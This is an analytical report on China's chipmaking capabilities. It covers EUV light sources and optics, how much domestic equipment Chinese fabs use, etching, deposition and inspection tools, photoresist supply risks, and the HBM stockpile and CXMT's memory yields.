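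### Discharge plasma

The second method sends a strong electric current through tin vapour between two electrodes. The current heats the vapour into plasma, and its magnetic field squeezes the plasma until it is hot and dense enough to emit EUV light. Zhao Yongpeng's group at the Harbin Institute of Technology uses a variant called laser-assisted discharge plasma, in which a laser first vaporises the tin. The current supplies most of the energy, so the source does not need a 20 kW laser.

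The electrodes are the weak point of a discharge source because they have to sit close to the plasma, which heats and erodes them, and more power makes both problems worse. For this reason, engineers mostly use discharge sources to inspect masks and test photoresist. Chinese media put the Harbin source at about 100 W, compared with about 600 W for ASML's production sources. It is unclear where the group measured the light or how long the source can sustain that power.

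Similar figures have misled the industry before. *104 W EUV Light Source Output Achieved* (2010) reported that Gigaphoton had announced a 104 W source and that a Japanese research consortium aimed to ship a production version in 2011. In 2011, ASML's sources at customers' sites were still at 10 W, and volume production did not begin until 2019.

The table shows estimates of how fast a scanner would run with each source. The estimates use the exposure and movement times of the 200 W scanner that Fomenkov and colleagues described, and assume that all the stated power enters the scanner. The last column shows how many machines SMIC would need to print N+3's 11 finest patterns with EUV on 60,000 wafers a month, if each machine averaged 60% of its rated speed.

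| Source | EUV power | Wafers per hour | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langdao Silex, 2026 | 15 W | 12 | About 130 |
| Harbin, as reported by Chinese media | 100 W | 62 | About 25 |
| ASML, 2018 | 250 W | 114 | About 13 |
| ASML, 2026 | 600 W | 169 | About 9 |

If only 3 W of Langdao's light reached the scanner, the machine would expose two or three wafers an hour. An EUV source as strong as Harbin's would be less powerful than ASML's, but it could still support useful production if it ran steadily and China could build a few dozen good scanners with such sources.

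### An accelerator as a light source

The third method, steady-state microbunching (SSMB), uses no tin. Electrons travel around a ring at nearly the speed of light, and magnets make them emit light. Normally each electron emits independently, so the light waves partly cancel out. In SSMB, a laser pushes the electrons into bunches shorter than the wavelength of the emitted light, so their waves reinforce one another. A bunch of N electrons emitting in step emits up to N times as much power as it would if they emitted at random. "Steady-state" means that the bunches persist from one lap to the next, which lets the ring emit light almost continuously.

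For EUV, the bunches must stay shorter than 13.5 nm as the electrons travel around a ring 100–150 metres long. Small differences in the electrons' energy or path tend to spread the bunches out again. If physicists can prevent this, the method would avoid tin debris and could offer more power than a plasma source. One ring might also supply several scanners, though a fault in the ring would then stop them all.

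Researchers at Tsinghua University lead China's work on using an accelerator as the light source and have reportedly received funding for a test site in Xiongan, a new city near Beijing. Tom's Hardware still describes the project as academic. An accelerator would replace only the light source, so China would also have to build the mirrors, mask and stages.

### Mirrors may be harder than light

The Shenzhen prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because the team has struggled to obtain optics like Zeiss's, according to Reuters' sources. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics got EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational in early 2025, but the optics still need considerable refinement. The institute has advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates.

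If each of the ten mirrors reflected 60% of the light instead of 67%, only a third as much would reach the wafer:

(0.60 / 0.67)^10 ≈ 0.33

A 100 W source would then perform like a 33 W one. A stronger source could make up for this loss, but not for a misshapen mirror, which blurs the pattern at any brightness. To correct the shape, engineers need instruments that measure errors smaller than an atom across a large curved surface, and China has to develop those too.

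Zeiss told Nikkei Asia that the optics for one high-NA machine have about 65,000 parts and take a year to produce. Standard EUV optics are simpler, but their mirrors still take months to make. *Machine EUV* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that the head of Zeiss puts China about 15 years behind in EUV. Zeiss knows the difficulty first-hand, but it also has a commercial interest in seeming hard to catch.

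### From first light to a working fleet

Announcements about Chinese lithography often call very different achievements "breakthroughs". The ladder below separates these achievements into milestones and places each project at the highest one that public reports support.

| Milestone | What the developer has to show | Chinese projects at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The physics should work | Tsinghua's SSMB source |
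| First light | A source produces the right wavelength | EUV sources from Lin Nan's team, Langdao Silex and Harbin |
| Complete prototype | Source, optics, mask and stages work together | Shenzhen EUV machine; possibly SMEE's SSA800 |
| First working chips | Printed layers line up well enough to make circuits | None confirmed |
| Fab trials | The machine runs on a chipmaker's wafers for months | Yuliangsheng and Aishengna's immersion scanner; SMEE's SSA600 |
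| Production-ready machine | Speed, overlay and uptime hold steady | None for immersion DUV or EUV |
| Commercial production | A fab sells chips made with it at an acceptable yield | SMEE's discontinued 248 nm scanner |
| Fleet in volume production | The maker delivers and services many machines a year | SMEE's i-line scanners, on a small scale |

Some placements are uncertain. Tom's Hardware writes that the Shenzhen machine has not exposed a wafer, but Reuters reported only that it had made no working chips. It may therefore have printed test patterns. The SSA600 may also belong higher if its reported mass production led to regular use. The immersion scanner has reached fab trials as a 28 nm-class machine but would have to repeat several of these steps to qualify for 7 nm production.

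Most of the work of developing an EUV machine comes after the prototype. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, 18 years before its customers began commercial production. AI Futures Project compares the Shenzhen machine with the demonstration tools that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, while analysts at the bank UBS put China's capabilities at about the level ASML had reached in 2004. AI Futures Project's comparison may be generous, since ASML's demonstration tools did not depend on parts salvaged from a competitor. But unlike ASML at that stage, the Shenzhen team knows that EUV works commercially, and roughly how. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that success was technically feasible and "just a question of timeline".

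Developers tend to publicize their machines early in development because they need money long before they have customers. CSIS argues that Chinese local governments, universities and companies exaggerate progress to win recognition and funding from Beijing. It gives the example of Xizhi, an electron-beam machine that officials in Hangzhou presented as a milestone. Xizhi can reportedly draw lines 8 nm wide, finer than a standard EUV scanner can print, but it draws them point by point, which is far too slow for making AI chips in large numbers.

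Secrecy can also hide progress. The Shenzhen team had been running its prototype for months before Reuters reported it, and Aishengna had existed for nearly three years before its name became public. Orders are harder to hide than prototypes. If SMIC, Hua Hong or CXMT bought a second batch of Aishengna's scanners after testing the first, and used them on layers where a bad exposure ruins the wafer, that would be better evidence of the scanners' quality than another prototype.

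## Other machines, parts and materials

A fab with enough scanners still needs hundreds of other machines, spare parts to keep them running and a steady supply of chemicals. Chinese firms have caught up much faster in some of these areas than in lithography. They remain weakest in inspection machines, photoresist and the precision parts inside their own equipment.

### How much equipment Chinese fabs buy at home

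Chinese suppliers provided 35% of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, up from 25% in 2024 and above the government's target of 30%. The figures come from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, as reported in TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). The share was over 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, 25% in inspection and measurement, and 18% in lithography.

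A market research summary, Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, gives a lower total of 23.2% for 2025, up from 8% in 2021, and forecasts 39% for 2030. Company revenues fit the lower total better. China spent a record $49.5 billion on fab equipment in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, and less in 2025. If it spent $45 billion, a 35% share would be worth about $16 billion and a 23% share about $10 billion. Four of the largest Chinese suppliers, Naura, AMEC, Piotech and ACM Research, had combined revenue of roughly $8.6 billion, with nine-month figures for Naura and Piotech scaled up to a full year. Other Chinese firms would have had to sell about $7 billion more to reach 35%. The association may be counting machines instead of money, which would give a higher share if Chinese machines are cheaper.

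According to Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), at least half the equipment for new capacity must be Chinese, though this rule is not publicly documented. Officials apply it when deciding whether to approve an expansion. The target for older processes should rise to about 70% by 2027, according to TrendForce. Advanced fabs can get waivers, as Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* reports, so a new 7 nm line may still use mostly foreign machines where export rules allow it.

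The rule also lets a fab choose which half of its equipment to buy at home. Suppose lithography and inspection machines take up 35% of its equipment budget, and it imports all of them. It can still comply by spending about 77% of the remaining budget in China. The rule therefore mostly helps makers of etching, deposition and cleaning machines, rather than makers of the lithography and inspection machines China most needs.

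Chinese toolmakers were already growing quickly. Naura's revenue was 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 and 27.14 billion yuan ($3.9 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, about six times the 2020 rate. AMEC's rose 36.6% in 2025 to 12.4 billion yuan. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) lists three Chinese companies among the 20 largest equipment makers in 2025, up from one in 2022. Much of this growth came from price cuts. Naura's gross margin fell 2.8 percentage points to 41.4% and AMEC's fell 1.9 points to 39.2%, according to Tom's Hardware. Piotech's profit fell 27% in the first half of 2025, although its revenue nearly doubled over the first nine months.

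SiCarrier, the Huawei-linked parent of the scanner maker Yuliangsheng, is trying to make equipment for most of the production line. In March 2025 it exhibited about 30 machines for etching, deposition, measurement and testing, and by September it reportedly had orders worth more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion). Patel and colleagues report that SiCarrier had raised $2.8 billion and that Huawei had bought over $9 billion of equipment, partly for its own fabs and partly to take apart and copy. The orders suggest there is demand, but neither they nor the exhibition shows how well the machines run in a fab.

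### Etching and deposition

An etching machine holds the wafer in a vacuum chamber filled with reactive gas. A radio-frequency field turns the gas into plasma. A voltage then pulls charged atoms straight down onto the wafer, so they cut into the bottom of a trench much faster than into its walls. The American company Lam Research leads the market. Naura and AMEC each had about 5% of world sales of dry etching machines in 2024, according to CSET.

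Etching is China's strongest major category of chip-making equipment. China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) reports that by June 2026 AMEC had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines. One of its machines for 5 nm chips has entered validation at TSMC, which can buy from any supplier and has no political reason to favour a Chinese one.

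Very deep, narrow holes remain harder to etch. If a hole is 50 times as deep as it is wide, an ion that enters one degree off vertical drifts sideways by almost the hole's full width, so it damages the wall instead of reaching the bottom. Memory makers need such holes for the capacitors that store data in DRAM, so they have more reason than SMIC to keep importing the best etching machines.

Deposition covers several methods. In physical vapour deposition (PVD), the machine knocks atoms off a block of metal and lets them settle on the wafer. In chemical vapour deposition (CVD), gases react on the wafer's surface and leave a solid film. Atomic layer deposition (ALD) is slower. The machine lets in a gas that sticks to the surface in a single layer, flushes out the excess, and lets in a second gas that reacts with that layer. Each cycle adds roughly 0.1 nm, so a 10 nm film takes about 100 cycles.

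CSET's figures show large differences between the three:

| Method | American share of world sales, 2024 | Chinese share, 2024 | Main Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVD | 86% | 10% | Naura |
| CVD | 78% | 7% | Piotech, Naura |
| ALD | Not given | Below 1% | None with a significant share |

Piotech's share of the plasma-assisted CVD machines on YMTC's flash memory lines doubled from 15% to 30%. Naura supplies more than 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines. ALD is a more serious gap for AI chips, because fabs use it to deposit the spacers in self-aligned multipatterning, where any unevenness carries over into the finished pattern.

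Japan's export rules also suggest that deposition is hard to replace. In 2023, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment. Of these, 11 are deposition machines and only three are etching machines, according to *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026). The 11 include some ALD machines and machines that deposit wiring metals such as cobalt and ruthenium.

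The machines that polish wafers flat are simpler, and China caught up in them quickly. China's share of world sales rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, nearly all of it from Hwatsing, whose machines are used by SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT. China also has 35% of sales of dry strippers, which remove leftover photoresist, but mainly because a Chinese state-backed investor bought the American company Mattson in 2016, rather than because of new Chinese technology. The dry stripper market is also small, at about $300 million a year, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching.

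According to TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment*, early Chinese machines can perform some steps of 7 nm production, but the main barrier to acceptable yields is a lack of close feedback from fabs. Foreign toolmakers have had that feedback for decades. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's founder and AMEC's chief executive have urged Chinese fabs to test domestic machines on production lines.

### Ion implantation and cleaning

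An ion implanter changes how well silicon conducts by firing charged atoms, such as boron or phosphorus, into the wafer. A magnet bends the beam to separate the wanted atoms from heavier and lighter ones, and an electric field then accelerates them into the wafer. The voltage sets how deep they go, and the beam current and exposure time set how many go in. The American firms Applied Materials and Axcelis make most of these machines.

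Chinese companies make ion implanters, but foreign suppliers still dominate China's purchases, according to Yole Group. Fabs implant ions at only some layers, so they need fewer implanters than etching machines. China can therefore meet its needs for some time with the implanters it has already imported, while Chinese suppliers test their own machines on older chips.

Fabs clean wafers repeatedly because even a particle smaller than the narrowest line can ruin a die. Washing becomes riskier as features shrink, because surface tension in the drying liquid can pull thin fins together and leave them stuck. Two Japanese companies, SCREEN and Tokyo Electron, lead the market for cleaning equipment.

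China's best-known supplier of cleaning machines is ACM Research, whose main operations are in Shanghai. It sold $901 million of equipment in 2025 and expects to sell up to $1.18 billion in 2026. Hua Hong has ordered ACM's cleaning machines for its 28 nm lines, where they reportedly run more than 90% of the time. Yole Group says China is advancing steadily in cleaning, but more slowly than in etching or deposition. Chinese fabs are most likely to need imports for cleaning around fins and other fragile structures.

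### Why inspection is hard to replace

Inspection machines search wafers for defects, and measurement machines check properties such as line width, film thickness and the alignment between layers.

An inspection machine usually compares the same spot on neighbouring dies. If the two images differ, one of the dies may have a defect. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 28 trillion squares 50 nm wide, so checking every square in an hour means processing nearly 8 billion a second. If only one square in a billion set off a false alarm, there would be 28,000 false alarms per wafer. Engineers can avoid most of these by making the machine less sensitive, but it then misses more real defects.

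Catching real defects without flagging harmless variation requires many examples of both. KLA, the American company that leads the market, has worked with the world's leading fabs for decades and has seen what defects look like in many processes. Chinese suppliers learn mainly from Chinese fabs, which run fewer advanced wafers.

A poor inspection machine is also difficult to recognise. A fab sees the damage from a faulty etching machine when it measures the wafer, but if an inspection machine misses defects, the fab finds out only when it tests the finished chips weeks later. To check a new Chinese model, a fab has to run the same wafers through a trusted foreign machine and compare the results. It loses that option as its foreign machines wear out.

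Chinese firms' share of China's market for inspection and measurement machines has risen by about ten percentage points since 2022. Machines for simpler measurements, such as film thickness, probably account for much of the rise. Financial News (2026) reported in September that Chinese firms still lag far behind the world leaders in advanced inspection and measurement. If new foreign machines were banned, existing fabs could keep using the ones they have, but new fabs would take longer to find the causes of low yield.

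### Foreign parts inside Chinese machines

A Chinese company can design and assemble a machine while buying its hardest-to-make parts abroad. An etching machine needs valves that open and close thousands of times without shedding particles, and pumps that hold a steady vacuum while corrosive gas flows through them. It also needs precise gas controllers and radio-frequency power supplies. An inspection machine needs a bright, stable laser, sensitive detectors and lenses with very small errors. Many of these parts come from specialised firms in Switzerland, Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States.

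Statistics on domestic equipment usually count the full price of a machine sold by a Chinese company as Chinese, even if some of its parts are imported. If imported parts made up 30% of the price, a 35% domestic share would include only about 25 percentage points of Chinese value. The domestic share can therefore rise even as China imports more parts.

Patel and colleagues use the Swiss company VAT, a leading maker of vacuum valves, to show how hard it is to control parts. Even if the United States restricts exports of American parts, VAT can continue to supply Chinese toolmakers because Switzerland has no matching controls. A single country without the controls can weaken them for every kind of machine that uses the part.

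AI Futures Project points out that many Chinese component suppliers grew out of university or state-supported research rather than existing commercial firms. A supplier that can make ten good valves in a laboratory still has to learn to make 10,000 that all last for years. Chinese toolmakers may have to keep buying foreign valves and lasers until domestic suppliers have shown they can make reliable parts in volume. Stockpiling helps because most of these parts keep for years, but toolmakers have to guess correctly which ones they will need.

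### Photoresist

Chipmakers choose photoresist by the wavelength of light that exposes it. KrF resist is made for 248 nm light from krypton fluoride lasers, ArF resist for 193 nm light from argon fluoride lasers, and EUV resist for 13.5 nm light. SMIC needs ArF resist for every immersion exposure.

Japanese firms dominate all three. Five companies (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical, Fujifilm and the American firm DuPont) have about 85% of the world photoresist market, according to TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026). The four Japanese firms have more than 70%. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo began developing photoresists in 1962, according to Mizuho Bank, so it has had over 60 years to refine its recipes.

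| Type | Main use in China | Estimates of Chinese producers' share |
|---|---|---|
| KrF | Coarser layers and older chips | Below 1% to over 15% |
| ArF | SMIC's advanced chips and many older ones | Below 1% to below 5% |
| EUV | None until China has a working EUV scanner | Still in research |

The estimates for KrF photoresist differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest may refer to the world market, while the highest, from Huxiu's Chinese commentary *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (2026), refers to China's own supply. China accounts for about 28% of world demand. If Chinese firms supplied 5% of China's demand, as TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) reports for KrF, they would have 1.4% of the world market, and if they supplied 15%, they would have about 4%. The different definitions therefore explain only part of the gap.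 By all the estimates, China depends heavily on imports for ArF, which matters most for AI chips.

The volume of photoresist needed is not the obstacle. SMIC's advanced lines need roughly 2.1 million immersion exposures a month. If each exposure used 2 millilitres of resist, the lines would use about 50 tonnes a year. The Chinese company Nata already has the capacity to make that much ArF resist.

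The hard part of making a photoresist is getting it to work in a particular process. It has to print fine detail, need little light and leave smooth edges, and improving one of these usually makes another worse. It also has to survive the etching that follows. *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production*, from Tom's Hardware, says each new node takes hundreds of rounds of testing between the supplier and the foundry. JSR is building a plant in Taiwan partly because sending samples back and forth adds weeks to each round.

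A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times describes a domestic KrF resist whose yield fell sharply in testing because it did not suit the temperature of the lithography process. The columnist expects large-scale replacement in advanced chipmaking to take three to five years. Xuzhou B&C, a supplier backed by Huawei's investment arm, aims to mass-produce advanced resists in five years. It says some of its KrF and ArF products have passed tests at leading foundries.

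#### Stocks, accidents and rumours

Photoresist degrades in storage, so a fab cannot stockpile several years' supply the way it can with scanners. TrendForce gives a shelf life of three to six months for the best grades, while a columnist quoted by Asia Times gives six to 12 months.

In 2021, an earthquake off Fukushima damaged Shin-Etsu's production line for KrF photoresist, and the company stopped supplying some Chinese fabs, according to SMM, a Chinese metals news service. SMIC's efficiency reportedly fell by about 20%, and YMTC delayed deliveries. The shortage involved one grade from one supplier, so a complete Japanese embargo would do much more damage.

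Relations between China and Japan worsened in November 2025, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. Chinese social media posts then claimed that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had stopped shipping photoresist. Canon and Nikon do not make photoresist, and Mitsubishi Chemical makes only an ingredient. Stock speculators appear to have spread the story, and shares in one Chinese materials company rose 46.5% in four trading days. A later report said Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo had paused shipments of ArF photoresist to certain fabs. Industry sources said instead that Shin-Etsu was short of KrF capacity and had limited sales to smaller customers. The Japanese government denied in December that exports had stopped.

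In June 2026 an article on the Chinese site NetEase claimed that the four main Japanese suppliers had stopped taking new Chinese orders for ArF and EUV photoresist. It said imports of chip-grade resist from Japan fell 95% in the first quarter, to 111 tonnes. Huxiu checked Chinese customs data and found that China imported more than 8,900 tonnes of photoresist from Japan between January and May, with no sudden drop in any month.

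The customs data rule out a general halt in photoresist imports, but not a halt in ArF resist, because they combine all grades. If SMIC's advanced lines use only about 50 tonnes of ArF resist a year, those imports could stop completely without visibly changing a monthly total of 1,500 to 2,000 tonnes. Neither the Japanese government nor the companies have confirmed a halt, which is stronger evidence against the claim. Japan's equipment controls, as Hamamoto summarises them, also do not list photoresist.

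A supply shock unrelated to Japan's relations with China began in early March 2026, when the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut supplies of naphtha, the oil product used to make the solvents in photoresist. Japan gets more than 40% of its naphtha from the Middle East. According to TrendForce's *Japan Photoresist Suppliers Flag Shortage Amid >40% Middle East Naphtha Reliance* (2026), Japanese photoresist suppliers could buy solvents from South Korea or China, but chipmakers such as Samsung would then have to requalify the resist, which typically takes about a year.

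A Chinese fab that switched to South Korean resist would face the same delay. Huxiu argues that South Korea has a complete ArF supply chain and could replace much of Japan's supply. It also argues that Japanese companies could not easily give up a $771 million-a-year market, because they need the sales to pay for research. That makes a voluntary halt unlikely, but a government that considered Taiwan's security at stake might accept the loss.

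### Mask blanks, wafers, gases and substrate film

A photomask for a DUV scanner starts as a blank, a very flat quartz plate with a thin film that blocks light. Japanese firms have more than 90% of the market for EUV blanks, according to Digital Today, and Japan's Hoya is also a leading supplier of the DUV blanks China uses. Chinese producers mainly make blanks for older chips. A fab can use a finished mask for thousands of wafers, so a cut-off of blanks would delay new chip designs before it affected existing ones. Blanks keep longer than photoresist, so stockpiling them is practical.

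Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan lead a small group of 300 mm silicon wafer suppliers that also includes companies from Taiwan, Germany and South Korea. China is better placed in wafers than in photoresist because domestic firms such as Eswin and NSIG already produce 300 mm wafers in volume. For the most advanced chips, their wafers still have to match the best imports in flatness and purity. A fab could reserve its remaining imported wafers for those chips and use Chinese ones for the rest.

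Foreign chipmakers also depend on China for some materials, including the tungsten in tungsten hexafluoride, a specialty gas. Fabs use the gas to deposit tungsten in the tiny connections inside chips. China dominates the world's tungsten supply, and its export controls have made the metal scarce. *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026) reports that the price of the gas had tripled in a year to more than 1,700 yuan ($251) a kilogram by June. Two Japanese producers planned to suspend production in July and had warned Samsung of possible disruption. A shortage of this gas would hurt China's competitors more than China.

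China itself has restricted trade in dichlorosilane, a gas used to deposit silicon films. Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade. Since 8 September 2026, Chinese importers have had to pay deposits of up to 99.2% on the Japanese product while China investigates whether Japanese firms sold it too cheaply, as Fortune's *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical* (2026) reports. The highest rate almost doubles what a fab has to pay up front. The Chinese government probably would not have done this if it thought its fabs had no alternative, although it may also have accepted higher costs to put pressure on Japan.

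The last material is an insulating film used in the chip's package. It separates the many thin layers of copper wiring in the substrate, the part of the package beneath the chip. Nearly all high-end substrates use a film from the Japanese company Ajinomoto. An AI chip's package needs more film than an ordinary processor's because its substrate is larger and has more layers. The film must be stored cold and lasts only months, so China cannot stockpile it for long. Chinese substitutes exist, but substrate makers would have to show that the substitutes do not crack or warp as a large package heats up and cools down.

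### How quickly a cut-off would be felt

The table ranks these inputs by how soon Chinese chip output would suffer if every foreign supplier stopped at once. The times are rough estimates based on typical stocks, shelf lives and testing periods. The estimates for machines assume that fabs can still service the ones they have.

| Input | Time until output suffers | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| ArF photoresist | 1–6 months | 3–5 years with Chinese products |
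| Specialty gases | 1–6 months | Up to 2 years; China already makes many |
| Substrate film | 3–6 months | 2–4 years |
| Silicon wafers | 3–9 months | 1–2 years for the best grades |
| Valves, pumps, lasers and optics | 6–12 months | 2–5 years, depending on the part |
| Mask blanks | 6–12 months, new designs first | 2–4 years |
| Etching, deposition and cleaning machines | 1–2 years, new capacity only | Under 2 years for most; 3–5 years for ALD and deep etching |
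| Ion implanters | 1–2 years, new capacity only | 3–5 years |
| Advanced inspection machines | 1–2 years, new capacity only | 5 years or more |

If Japan alone stopped selling photoresist, South Korean products could shorten the gap to about a year. The United States can restrict inspection machines and implanters largely on its own, because American companies lead in both, but the effect would build slowly. The materials that could stop production within months come mostly from Japan. An embargo on them would also halt production of ordinary chips for cars, phones and appliances, and China could retaliate by withholding rare earths.

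## High-bandwidth memory

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was limiting China's AI chip production in 2026. An AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, sit in the chip's memory while the model runs. The chip has to read the weights again for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and with slow memory it spends most of its time waiting for them. HBM avoids much of this wait by sending data over more than a thousand wires at once. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) estimates that HBM makes up half the production cost of an AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97% of the world's HBM wafers.

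### From DRAM wafer to finished stack

The fab starts with a DRAM wafer and adds through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical copper connections that carry power and signals from one die to the next. An etching machine cuts holes 3–5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep. Deposition machines line the holes with insulator and metal, and a plating machine fills them with copper. A via 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep is only ten times as deep as it is wide, so it is much easier to etch than the holes for DRAM capacitors.

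The vias end inside the silicon, so the fab has to expose them from behind. It glues the wafer face down to a carrier, grinds it from 775 micrometres to about 50, and etches the back until the copper shows. It also puts tiny solder bumps on both sides. A dicing machine then cuts the wafer into dies. The vias take up space, which is one reason HBM needs so many wafers. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for its ordinary DDR4 memory.

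A bonding machine stacks eight or twelve of these dies on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies, then press and heat each layer in turn. SK Hynix melts the solder in the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. This is faster and the stack sheds heat better, but thin dies are more likely to warp.

*How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) reports that CXMT is adopting SK Hynix's method. CXMT cannot buy the compound SK Hynix uses, because the Japanese company NAMICS developed it with SK Hynix and supplies it only to SK Hynix. Developing a Chinese compound that allows a high yield would probably take years of joint work.

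### How losses add up in an eight-layer stack

One bad die can ruin a stack, so manufacturers test the dies before stacking them. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies pass, and that 70% of its eight-die stacks survive assembly. At the density of SK Hynix's HBM3, a die holding 2 GB would measure about 100 mm², and about 640 would fit on a wafer. One wafer would then give:

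- 640 dies × 35% = 224 good dies
- 224 / 8 = 28 stacks
- 28 × 70% ≈ 20 good stacks

Without the first test, only about one stack in 4,400 would contain eight good dies (0.35^8). Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) puts SK Hynix's overall yield at around 70%, which would give 56 stacks from the same wafer.

Assembly losses grow with height. An eight-die stack has eight bonds, counting the one to the base die. If 70% of stacks survive, each bond succeeds about 95.6% of the time:

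0.956^8 ≈ 0.70

If each bond succeeded 95.6% of the time, only 58% of twelve-die stacks would survive (0.956^12). At a 99% success rate, 92% of eight-die stacks and 89% of twelve-die stacks would survive. Real losses rise faster with stack height than these figures imply, because slight tilts that are harmless over a few layers can add up to a serious tilt in a tall stack.

### The machines and the restrictions on them

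| Step | Main foreign makers | Chinese makers | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing the memory cells | ASML | Aishengna, in fab trials | EUV and the best immersion scanners |
| Etching the vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | AMEC, Naura | Lam's machines, but not Tokyo Electron's |
| Lining and filling the vias | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura, for the linings | Yes |
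| Holding and thinning wafers | EV Group, SUSS MicroTec, DISCO | No established supplier | Only some thinning machines |
| Cutting out the dies | DISCO, Panasonic | No established supplier | No |
| Bonding the stack | Hanmi, Hanwha, ASMPT | Maxwell, for hybrid bonding | Sources disagree |
| Checking bumps and bonds | Camtek, Onto Innovation, KLA | No established supplier | No |

A DRAM maker that wants to switch to HBM mainly needs more machines for making vias. The controls cover much of this equipment, but Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that CXMT could still buy leading machines from Japan. Chinese machines may also be good enough. AMEC advertises an etching machine that cuts vias as narrow as 1 micrometre, well below the 3–5 micrometres that HBM needs, but the advertised figures give little information about the machine's speed or reliability.

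Patel and colleagues say the controls cover the bonding machines that the South Korean company Hanmi makes for HBM3, while Zakaria says they do not cover HBM bonding equipment at all. The disagreement matters little for current production because older bonders can do the work, more slowly but at little extra cost. Servicing may matter more. In April 2025 Hanmi withdrew its technicians from SK Hynix in a dispute over orders, and SK Hynix risked having to stop shipments within weeks or months.

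Naura, Maxwell and U-Precision are developing Chinese machines for HBM assembly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. It is unclear whether any are ready for mass production. CXMT has reportedly stockpiled enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. After that, it would have to rely more on Chinese machines or on whatever it could still import.

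### The stockpile

China's AI chips have so far depended mostly on HBM that Chinese companies bought before they lost access to it. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that China acquired roughly 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. It had struggled to sell its HBM to makers of Western AI chips, so it had the stock and a reason to sell.

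Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile and lost a fifth of its chips in packaging. Its assumptions imply the following balance:

| | Million stacks |
|---|---|
| Total stockpile | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share | 10.4 |
| Used for about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each | −1.5 |
| Used for about 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, with eight stacks each | −6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

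The remaining HBM would supply 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it thinks Huawei also used smuggled HBM in 2025, which left more of the stockpile for 2026. Huawei's production plans for 2026 would use all of it. Patel and colleagues had expected the shortage to begin by the end of 2025, so either smuggling or slower production seems to have made the supply last longer.

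Huawei cannot use the remaining stacks in its HBM stockpile for its newest chips. Most are HBM2E, an older generation, and hold 16 GB each. The Ascend 950DT needs faster stacks of at least 24 GB, so Huawei has to find a new supply for it.

Smuggling provides some of that supply. Intermediaries have attached HBM to simple processors that are legal to ship to China, where buyers remove the memory and reuse it. Wang and colleagues believe Chinese companies still obtain HBM3 through offices and partners abroad. Reuters' sources say memory from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled HBM will be enough for only about 80,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, but it infers the quantity from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative.

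### CXMT has wafers but little HBM

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 9% of global revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Wang and colleagues estimate that only a small part of its capacity goes to HBM:

| End of year | All wafers per month | HBM wafers per month | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
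| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

Morgan Stanley also expects CXMT's total capacity to reach 500,000 by 2028, according to *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (Chen, 2026). The HBM figures are less certain because they depend on what CXMT chooses to make, and it currently has good reasons to choose ordinary DRAM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as much memory as a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide shortage has driven up the price of ordinary DRAM. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, with almost no HBM sales.

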